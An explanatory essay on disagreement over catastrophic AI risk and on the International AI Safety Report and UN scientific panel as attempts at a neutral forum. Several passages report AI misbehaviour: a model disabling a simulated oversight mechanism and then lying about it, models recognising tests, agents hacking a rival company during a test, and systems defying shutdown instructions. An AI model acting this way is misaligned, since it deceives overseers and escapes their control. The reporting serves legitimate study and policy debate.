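# Why no neutral forum has bridged catastrophic and dismissive views of AI risk

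## What do the two sides disagree about, and what would a neutral forum do?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the technology could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and about how much weight governments should give to the possibility. People who take the catastrophic view believe that AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a comparable disaster, and that policy should reflect this. People who take the dismissive view believe that such a disaster is too unlikely or too speculative to guide policy. Many of them reject the label "dismissive", which is used here for convenience, and many worry about other harms from AI.

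The argument over AI risk goes back to online forums of the 1990s. It reached a wider public in 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gave both sides' reasons, but readers had no obvious place to find out which side had the better evidence. The question has no neutral forum, meaning a body or procedure that both sides accept as a fair way to weigh evidence and record disagreement.

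### The catastrophic view

The case for catastrophic risk starts from the fact that engineers build modern AI by training a large network on data and then testing what comes out, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on this fact. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* sums up their claims: nothing stops AI at the human level, the goals developers specify in training will no longer be the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself, and engineers cannot inspect a trained network's plans. A related idea is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help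 with almost any final goal.

People who hold the catastrophic view describe several ways software could kill people. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, lists engineered viruses, cyberattacks and manipulation through conversation. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a much smarter system might trick a human into building and releasing a pathogen. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, puts more emphasis on people giving AI power by letting it make decisions, including whom to kill in war.

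Estimates of the risk vary widely within this camp. Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. Soares thinks extinction is the most likely outcome. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, where loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. These differing beliefs support different policies. Krueger wants AI development to stop now, while Amodei runs a company that builds AI. But they all consider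 even the lowest of these figures far too high to ignore.

### Three kinds of dismissive view

The most developed alternative is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but slowly. They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products, and both from adoption, and argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. Electricity didn't show up in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the work inside them. Safety concerns slow adoption further. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests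 but then missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so society has many points at which to intervene. They say this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves. Fast progress in capabilities therefore does not refute their view. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan rejects the word "skeptics" and calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about. But he and Kapoor oppose drastic measures that presuppose an uncontrollable superintelligence, and they expect those measures to do harm if AI turns out to be normal.

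The two sides directly disagree on one point, whether serious harm can begin before deployment. The Los Angeles Times reported that in the summer of 2026 some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into a rival company during a test of how far AI would go to solve a problem. To someone with the catastrophic view, that looks like harm from inside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. That answer depends on those limits holding, and in this case one company's defences failed.

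Other critics object to the question itself. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists treat industry insiders as experts, whether they make promises or give warnings, and label everyone else a sceptic. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and now leads AI science at the AI Now Institute, argued in Scripps News that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, or it starts to resemble a religious one. Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) adds that talk of extinction distracts from job losses and the environmental damage caused by data centres. The same column cites Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who calls the forecasts "prophecies" because each rests on untestable assumptions. His own team had studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering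 as routes to extinction, and conceded that it could not rule the threat out.

A third group fears the effects of regulating AI. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that software has no goals of its own, that some companies welcome regulation because it would shut out competitors, and that the greatest risk is Chinese dominance in AI. Industry figures with ties to the White House now make a similar case against restrictions that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

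These last two groups may agree on little except that extinction is a poor guide to policy. Those who stress present harms mostly want regulators to do more about problems other than extinction, while Andreessen wants regulators to do less. A forum could easily lose one group by winning over the other.

### How researchers are spread between the poles

Public debate favours people with firm opinions. Surveys reach the rest, though the answers depend heavily on the question.

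Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked them for probabilities. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. On one wording the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The gap suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked an open question about the one thing that worried researchers most about AI. Their sample was 4,260 researchers, and about 3% of those who answered this question named existential risk. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were each named more often. In the same survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

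Both results can be right, because someone may give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud next year. Karanam, who coded most of the answers, also notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a slightly larger group (4%) named the control or alignment of AI, which many people who hold the catastrophic view would call the same worry. The survey ran in mid-2024, before much of the recent progress in AI, and only about one in thirteen of the researchers invited started it.

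O'Donovan and colleagues object to the earlier survey on principle. They point out that it came from an organisation focused on existential risk, and argue that by asking for probabilities it treated researchers as having privileged knowledge and left no room for other ways of framing the problem. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report taking significant steps to reduce and measure bias. Such steps can help show whether the wrong people answered, but they cannot resolve an objection to the questions themselves.

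*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind this disagreement. The 111 experts who replied fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent. Their views overlapped, however. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The sample was small, with a response rate of about 10%.

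The most useful recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that by 2100 AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Some of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore be disagreement about how fast AI will progress. In the previous wave, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be on the scale of electricity, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, and another 35% chance that it will be bigger.

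Some estimates are larger, but they need careful interpretation. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate risks anonymously over three rounds in late 2025. The panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, but the study defined catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors put the risk by 2050 at 60–80%, others thought the evidence very weak, and a third group held that nobody knows enough to give a number.

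### Three jobs for a forum

A forum could summarise the evidence, map the disagreement or negotiate policy, and these call for different people.

In an expert assessment, appointed experts formally review existing research and summarise what it shows for decision-makers. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, trace the international model to the United Nations committee on atomic radiation, which dates from 1955. Its members evaluate the science and leave standards and enforcement to other bodies, and Velasco and colleagues credit this separation with keeping the committee neutral. The model works best where researchers already agree on what counts as evidence. Velasco and colleagues find no scientific consensus yet on what AI is or what it might do.

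Mapping the dispute requires less agreement. It aims to describe the dispute so that each side recognises its own position, and to identify the cruxes, which are the questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute. The Delphi study, the method Saeri and colleagues used, partly serves this purpose. Experts rate a risk, read one another's anonymous reasons and rate it again. Differences caused by a misread definition tend to shrink, and those that remain are more likely to be real. A map can be useful even if nobody changes their mind. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) mostly kept their views after debating extinction risk at length.

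Negotiators need the authority to commit a government or a company, and they succeed when they reach a deal, whether or not it follows from the evidence. Negotiation can also become mixed with assessing the evidence. The UN's climate panel, for example, uses line-by-line approval, in which governments must agree on each sentence of a summary that scientists have written, so bargaining can affect what the summary says.

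### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

David Cash and colleagues proposed the three usual tests of an assessment in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003). An assessment is credible if its audience thinks it is technically sound, and legitimate if the audience thinks the process was fair and took its concerns and values into account. It is relevant, which they call salience, if it bears on a choice someone has to make, in time to affect it. Each audience judges all three for itself, so a report can pass with one group and fail with another. Cash and colleagues also found that efforts to raise one can lower another. For example, a panel that adds members to represent more interests may gain legitimacy but look less expert.

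Research can be credible but arrive too late to inform policy, as happened with acid rain in the US. Congress set up a ten-year research programme in 1980, and its scientists spent about half a billion dollars on work that their peers largely respected. But the programme's final assessment came out in 1991, after Congress had passed its acid rain controls in 1990.

For AI, legitimacy is the harder test. O'Donovan and colleagues' complaint about the 2023 survey is largely about legitimacy, and better sampling would not answer it. In Bender's view, a panel takes a side if it opens by asking "how likely is extinction?", but leaving the question out takes the other side.

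The political scientist Roger Pielke drew a further distinction in *The Honest Broker* (2007), between experts who argue for one course of action and experts who lay out several. He calls the first group issue advocates and does not object to them if they are open about their advocacy. He does object to stealth advocacy, in which experts present a policy they prefer as if it followed from the science. An honest broker widens or clarifies the choice and leaves others to make it, which Pielke thinks a varied committee can do better than any one person. On AI, such a committee would have to compare the ban on superintelligence proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders, outside checks on models, Narayanan and Kapoor's programme of resilience, tighter rules on present harms, and no new rules at all. It would also have to explain what a person must believe about AI for each option to make sense.

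## How was the International AI Safety Report set up, and who accepts it?

The International AI Safety Report is the largest attempt so far at an expert assessment of AI risk. About a hundred researchers and officials contribute to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Governments had tried to set up something similar five years before the report was commissioned.

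### Plans for a panel

In December 2018 Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The United States was the only G7 country to hold out. White House officials objected that the panel would duplicate work at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and might burden companies with rules. By the time the United States joined in 2020, partly to counter China's influence, the plan had become the Global Partnership on AI. Fifteen members launched it that June, with a secretariat at the OECD and expert groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. The groups ran projects and wrote papers, but nobody asked them to assess the science regularly. China never joined, and in 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's AI programme.

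ChatGPT revived the original idea. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued that politicians were about to regulate something they did not understand, and that a body run by computer scientists should tell them what AI could do and what was coming. Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues published a fuller plan, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (2023), with co-authors including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. Their panel would have no regulatory powers and would need secure funding of its own. It would cover only safety and security, and would protect trade secrets so that companies would share detailed information.

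Under this plan, the panel would summarise research as the IPCC does, but governments would not approve its reports line by line. Suleyman and colleagues wanted it to be independent of political interference, which would let it work faster and make its findings harder to weaken. However, a government can more easily ignore a text it never agreed to. The proposal also had a conflict of interest, since Suleyman and Amodei were both running companies that the panel would assess. Suleyman and colleagues listed funding, governance and the danger of politicisation as problems still to solve.

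Days later, in November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. They supported a report on the science but did not set up a permanent panel. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to deliver the report, provided the staff, and agreed to keep doing so until the participating countries found a long-term international home for it (UK government, 2025). The secretariat for the 2026 edition was still at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works.

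### How the report is made

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure. The chair, Bengio, appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and he has the final decision on the report's scope and wording. The writers review existing research and do no experiments for the report. They may cite work that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for review, but they are supposed to explain the limits of that work.

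A team of more than 30 drafted the 2026 edition, and outside specialists read the early versions. A combined draft then went to the senior advisers, companies, civil society organisations, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers incorporated comments where they thought it appropriate. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the panel gave "technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy. The report itself makes no policy recommendations.

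The UK government said that the IPCC and similar bodies had inspired these rules, but unlike the IPCC's, they don't let any government block a sentence. The chair and secretariat look for consensus on the panel, and if they don't find it, the chair decides. A member who still disagrees can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

One member has used that right. An appendix to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) contains two notes from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He found the report's tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's influence on policymakers. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Neither full edition has a section of this kind, perhaps because the writers met the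 panel's objections or because members saw little point in recording them. Seoighe stayed on the panel and told Silicon Republic (*'The stakes are high'*, 2025) that he acted as a conduit to Ireland's AI experts.

The role of companies also changed. Bengio kept private-sector representatives out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's nominee to the panel worked for Sony. He then invited companies to submit evidence, reasoning that they had driven most recent advances and did much of the research on risk. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

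The list of contributors is probably the report's best claim to be a neutral forum. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, worked on the same text as Geoffrey Hinton. Kapoor helped write both editions, and Narayanan advised on both. But neither edition lists as contributors Emily Bender or Heidy Khlaaf, who object to the question itself, or anyone who argues, as Marc Andreessen does, that regulation is the greater danger.

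### How the two editions describe disagreement about loss of control

The two sides disagree most about loss of control, so the report's wording on it is a good test. Both editions mention that some experts "give credence to outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity", but the editions differ on how likely experts think such outcomes are.

| | Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report* | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
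|---|---|---|
| Experts who doubt it | "some consider it implausible" | "Some experts consider such scenarios implausible" |
| Experts in between | "a modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention" | No separate group |
| Experts who are most worried | "some consider it likely to occur" | "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" |
| Period in question | "within the next several years" | None given |
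| Recent change in AI systems | "modest advancement" in abilities that could undermine control | "more advanced planning and oversight-undermining capabilities" |

The 2026 wording no longer mentions experts who think loss of control is likely. The middle group may now include them, since anyone who thinks a disaster is likely also thinks it is likely enough to merit attention. But a minister who read only the 2026 summary would not learn that some experts expect loss of control.

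By 2026, there was more evidence for concern about loss of control. The International AI Safety Report 2026 described a laboratory study in which researchers told a model to reach a goal "at all costs". The model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false answers about what it had done. Models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested, so good results in safety tests had become weaker evidence of safe behaviour in use. The report still concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control. It noted that agents failed on longer tasks, but that the length of task they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

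The newer edition is more useful on why experts disagree. Bengio and colleagues separate three questions: whether AI systems will have the abilities needed to escape control, whether they will tend to use them that way, and whether people will deploy them where they could do serious damage. Experts who find the scenario implausible tend to say that the abilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch bad behaviour in time. These may be cruxes of the disagreement, and researchers could look for evidence on each. The 2025 edition offered another possible crux, the speed of progress. Bengio wrote there that if progress was extremely rapid, nobody could rule out AI gaining the abilities needed for loss of control within several years, but that this was unlikely in that time if progress was slower.

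Neither edition indicates how many experts hold each view, so "some" could mean a tenth of the field or half of it. The writers brought in the Forecasting Research Institute for the 2026 edition, but to help forecast capabilities. Despite their faults, the surveys are more useful for deciding how seriously to take the most worried group.

### Which governments back it?

Thirty countries, including China and the United States, nominated panel members for the 2025 edition, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The 2026 edition credits "over 30 countries and international organisations", a count that includes those three organisations. A summary with the same title by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) puts the number of countries at 29. The United States is the only country on the 2025 list that is missing from the 2026 list.

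The United States seems to have withdrawn late. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on panel members, updated in July 2025, still named a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. An interim update that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published in November still counted 30 countries. Bengio later confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department gave no explanation. The United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, so its decision may have had little to do with the report's content and is poor evidence of whether American officials found the report biased.

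*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) describes the report as "backed by" the panel, but it uses the phrase loosely. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its writers or of any government that supported it. A government that nominates a panel member commits to very little. The member advises the chair and is supposed to promote the findings at home. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*, for example, names the country's panel member, lists the main findings and says they show a need for better risk management. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, now has no official assigned to promote the findings.

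The membership is thus roughly the reverse of the Global Partnership's, which had the United States and lacked China. Neither body has kept both.

### Objections from both sides

People objected to the word "safety" before the report existed. In October 2023 more than 100 unions and campaign groups wrote to the British prime minister that the Bletchley summit focused too much on remote existential risks and excluded people already affected by AI. The report took its subject and its name from that summit. The name also leaves out the benefits of AI. In the 2025 edition Bengio called those benefits vast but put them outside the report's scope, and warned that policymakers would have to weigh both benefits and risks. Someone who thinks the benefits clearly outweigh the risks could therefore accept every sentence in the report and still find it misleading as a whole.

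Bengio replied that he used the word broadly. He pointed out in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the interim version dealt with bias, disinformation and environmental damage as well as loss of control. That was a good answer in 2024, but it is weaker now because the 2026 team narrowed the focus to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI and dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. It left broader concerns to other assessments, such as the one by the UN's scientific panel, which Bengio also helps to lead. The writing group changed too. Deborah Raji, known for her work on bias in facial recognition, and Emma Strubell, who studies the energy use of AI, wrote for the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one. The new writers included two from Forethought, a research group concerned with the transition to superintelligent AI.

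There is a reasonable case for the narrower focus. Both editions are built around what Bengio calls the evidence dilemma, in which governments that act early act on weak evidence, and governments that wait for strong evidence may act too late. The dilemma is sharpest for new risks, so a scientific summary may help most there. But this will not persuade people who think attention to future risks takes attention away from present ones, so the choice of focus in effect serves one part of the audience better.

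The choice of Bengio as chair raises a similar problem. In 2023 he signed the call for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and the one-sentence statement on extinction. Shortly before Bengio's appointment, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused him and Hinton of giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. LeCun was attacking Bengio's advocacy, not the report, but the accusation shows how part of the field already saw him. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer designs for AI. His opinions matter more than they would if he were one vote among many, because the report's rules let him choose the writers and settle the wording.

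In Bengio's defence, he is open about his views. In the Transformer interview *Yoshua Bengio*, he called for an international agreement on AI and made clear that he was speaking as a researcher, not as chair, so Roger Pielke's complaint about stealth advocacy does not apply to him. Narayanan and Kapoor also contributed to both editions, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought the result was fixed in advance. Still, a committee that advises one person, who has the final say, falls short of the varied committee that Pielke recommended.

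From the catastrophic side, the natural objection is that the wording is too mild. A sentence that sets "implausible" beside "sufficiently likely" gives the two opinions equal weight whatever the evidence for each. If the evidence favours the worried experts, that is false balance, the presentation of two positions as equally supported when they are not. Bengio himself is blunter in interviews. He told Transformer that several concerns had been only theoretical until that year and that "we can't be in total denial" about them. (Khlaaf could make the same charge of false balance in reverse, since she doubts that claims about extinction are scientific at all.)

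The best reply is that a summary of research should not go beyond the research, and that the rules require the writers to present disagreement objectively. But the research ages quickly. Work on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced results from a model called o3 that were good enough for Bengio to add a note at the front, telling readers to allow for the advance when they read the risk assessments. The team responded with two interim updates in late 2025. By November 2026 the AI Security Institute, which helps to run the report's secretariat, was telling the British prime minister that AI capabilities could outrun human oversight on the current course. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be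 adequate for much more capable systems. This does not contradict the February report, which assessed the systems of 2025, but a minister who relied on the report alone would have had an out-of-date picture within the year.

### From Bletchley to Manchester

Each version of the report was timed for a summit, but the summits' focus shifted away from safety. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including China and the United States, joined the EU in a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Bengio presented the interim report in Seoul in May 2024. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. There the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. About 60 countries signed the closing statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. British officials complained that the statement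 was unclear about global governance and contained too little on national security. The same week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote in a foreword to the report's 2026 edition that for his country and the Global South, safety was closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to data and computing power was essential. Bengio told Transformer beforehand that he expected no treaties from the summit. The summits had broadened from safety to growth and access, while the report had narrowed to emerging risks. This may work as a division of labour, but it leaves the report less connected to the meetings that gave it an audience.

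Britain now wants to bring safety back through the G20, a group of large economies whose presidency it takes over from the United States in December 2026. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the plan at the UN in September. NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reports that he hopes for a single set of global principles and standards. On 30 November he gave it a name, the Manchester Compact, and four aims, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

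- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, in areas such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute will publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the summit dates as 27–28 November 2027.

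Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" in his UN speech and took as his model the small working groups that the G20 formed in the 2008 financial crisis, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). He was not using the phrase in Pielke's sense, since he is negotiating for a particular outcome, a compact that he wants countries to sign. Its central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, already assumes that loss of control is a problem worth a treaty-like agreement. This puts the AI Security Institute in an awkward position, because it helps run the secretariat of a report that must stay neutral on policy while also drafting standards for a policy its own government is promoting.

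Whether the compact can succeed depends mostly on Washington and Beijing. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises an analysis by Politico, describes a British government caught between AI companies' increasingly grave warnings and an American administration that resists international regulation. One person familiar with the talks suggested something like a coalition of the willing. The G20 recently went ahead without the United States, which boycotted its November 2025 summit in Johannesburg. There, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed his own global AI compact, with human oversight and a ban on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. Mohan (2025), in *India's message clear, trade should be trusted*, reports that the other leaders adopted a declaration over American objections, and that the White House then accused South Africa of weaponising its presidency.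 A Manchester Compact agreed in the same way would not commit the United States, whose government has the most power over the leading AI companies.

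## Why is the UN scientific panel's neutrality disputed?

The United Nations has set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence to produce a second international assessment of AI. On paper, the panel avoids several weaknesses of the International AI Safety Report. It covers the benefits of AI as well as the risks, was created by the General Assembly rather than one host government, and makes its 40 members jointly responsible for the text instead of giving a chair the final say. Critics still questioned its independence within about a week of its first report.

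### Forty members and no rulebook

An advisory body to UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the panel in 2024. In September of that year, governments accepted the idea in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly settled the details by consensus in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. Each year they must summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a way that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join.

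Candidates must also disclose their conflicts of interest. A June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), only encouraged disclosure and did not limit how many members could come from one country or institution. The final text also lets governments question the co-chairs up to twice a year, compared with one session in the draft. None of these changes gave governments power over what the panel writes. The resolution contains no approval step, and the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel states that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Governments can still influence the panel by deciding at a review in 2027 whether it continues.

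The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI, which excludes part of the case for catastrophic risk. David Krueger's worry that people will let AI decide whom to kill in war falls outside the mandate. The panel has also excluded chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military.

An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Guterres chose 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries and submitted them to the Assembly as a single list. The United States, China and Germany each had two people on it. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

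### The vote of 12 February 2026

The United States insisted on a recorded vote on the list. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate anything, so she misdescribed its job. But her objection makes more sense to someone who thinks international rules are the main danger. The panel presents its findings to an annual meeting on AI governance, and such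 a person could see the whole arrangement as a step towards those rules, whatever the reports contain and whichever scientists write them.

Ukraine's objection was narrower. Its delegate supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. He said the expert's close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, raised concerns about a potential conflict of interest. Rules on when members must step aside could address this kind of complaint, but the panel had no rules yet.

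Countries that welcomed the panel wanted different things from it. Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on how to write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. China's delegate asked them to make a "core issue" of capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use and govern AI.

### Two ideas of independence

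The panel lacked rules because governments could not agree on any. The fullest account of the negotiations comes from Tony Oweke, who took part for a bloc of 134 developing countries and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke writes that developing countries wanted a limited way for governments to guide the panel's administration, and more say over nominations, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

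The speeches on the day of adoption fit his account. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that Iraq, speaking for the developing countries, said they had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up their priorities. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence.

Both sides had reasonable fears. Developing countries have few of the leading AI companies or laboratories, and a panel that no government can guide might overlook what matters to them. In the terms of David Cash and his colleagues, they worried about legitimacy and relevance. Richer countries worried about credibility, which political bargaining can damage, a common complaint about the UN's climate panel. Oweke had a side in this dispute, but his article is fairly even-handed. He warns that too much government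 involvement can compromise the science and that complete isolation can make it irrelevant.

In his view, governments then adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency. At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, review and decision-making. The AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write and apply such rules themselves. Guterres told the members at their first meeting that they would establish working methods, set priorities and deliver an assessment within a few months (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*), so they were writing the rules and the report at the same time.

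Governments found it easier to agree that the panel should be independent of technology companies and of the UN's own agencies. It is not fully independent of either. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms, and Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that in September 2026 the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. Oweke also recalls that member states did not want to entrust the secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the secretariat with help from other agencies, though the UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

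### Catastrophe in the preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. According to the United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half.

The panel promises a "balanced" analysis, which it defines as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This definition does not invite false balance, because it commits the members to weigh evidence rather than give each camp equal space. But it treats all disagreement as a matter of how optimistic or pessimistic people are. That leaves out Emily Bender's complaint that the question about extinction is itself loaded, and the fear that regulation would do more harm than AI.

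The panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its first example is that AI could help novices commit fraud, mount cyberattacks or misuse biotechnology. It also says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, that nothing guarantees AI agents will follow instructions, and that some systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. In a later chapter, the panel writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that using AI to write the code for new AI increases the likelihood further.

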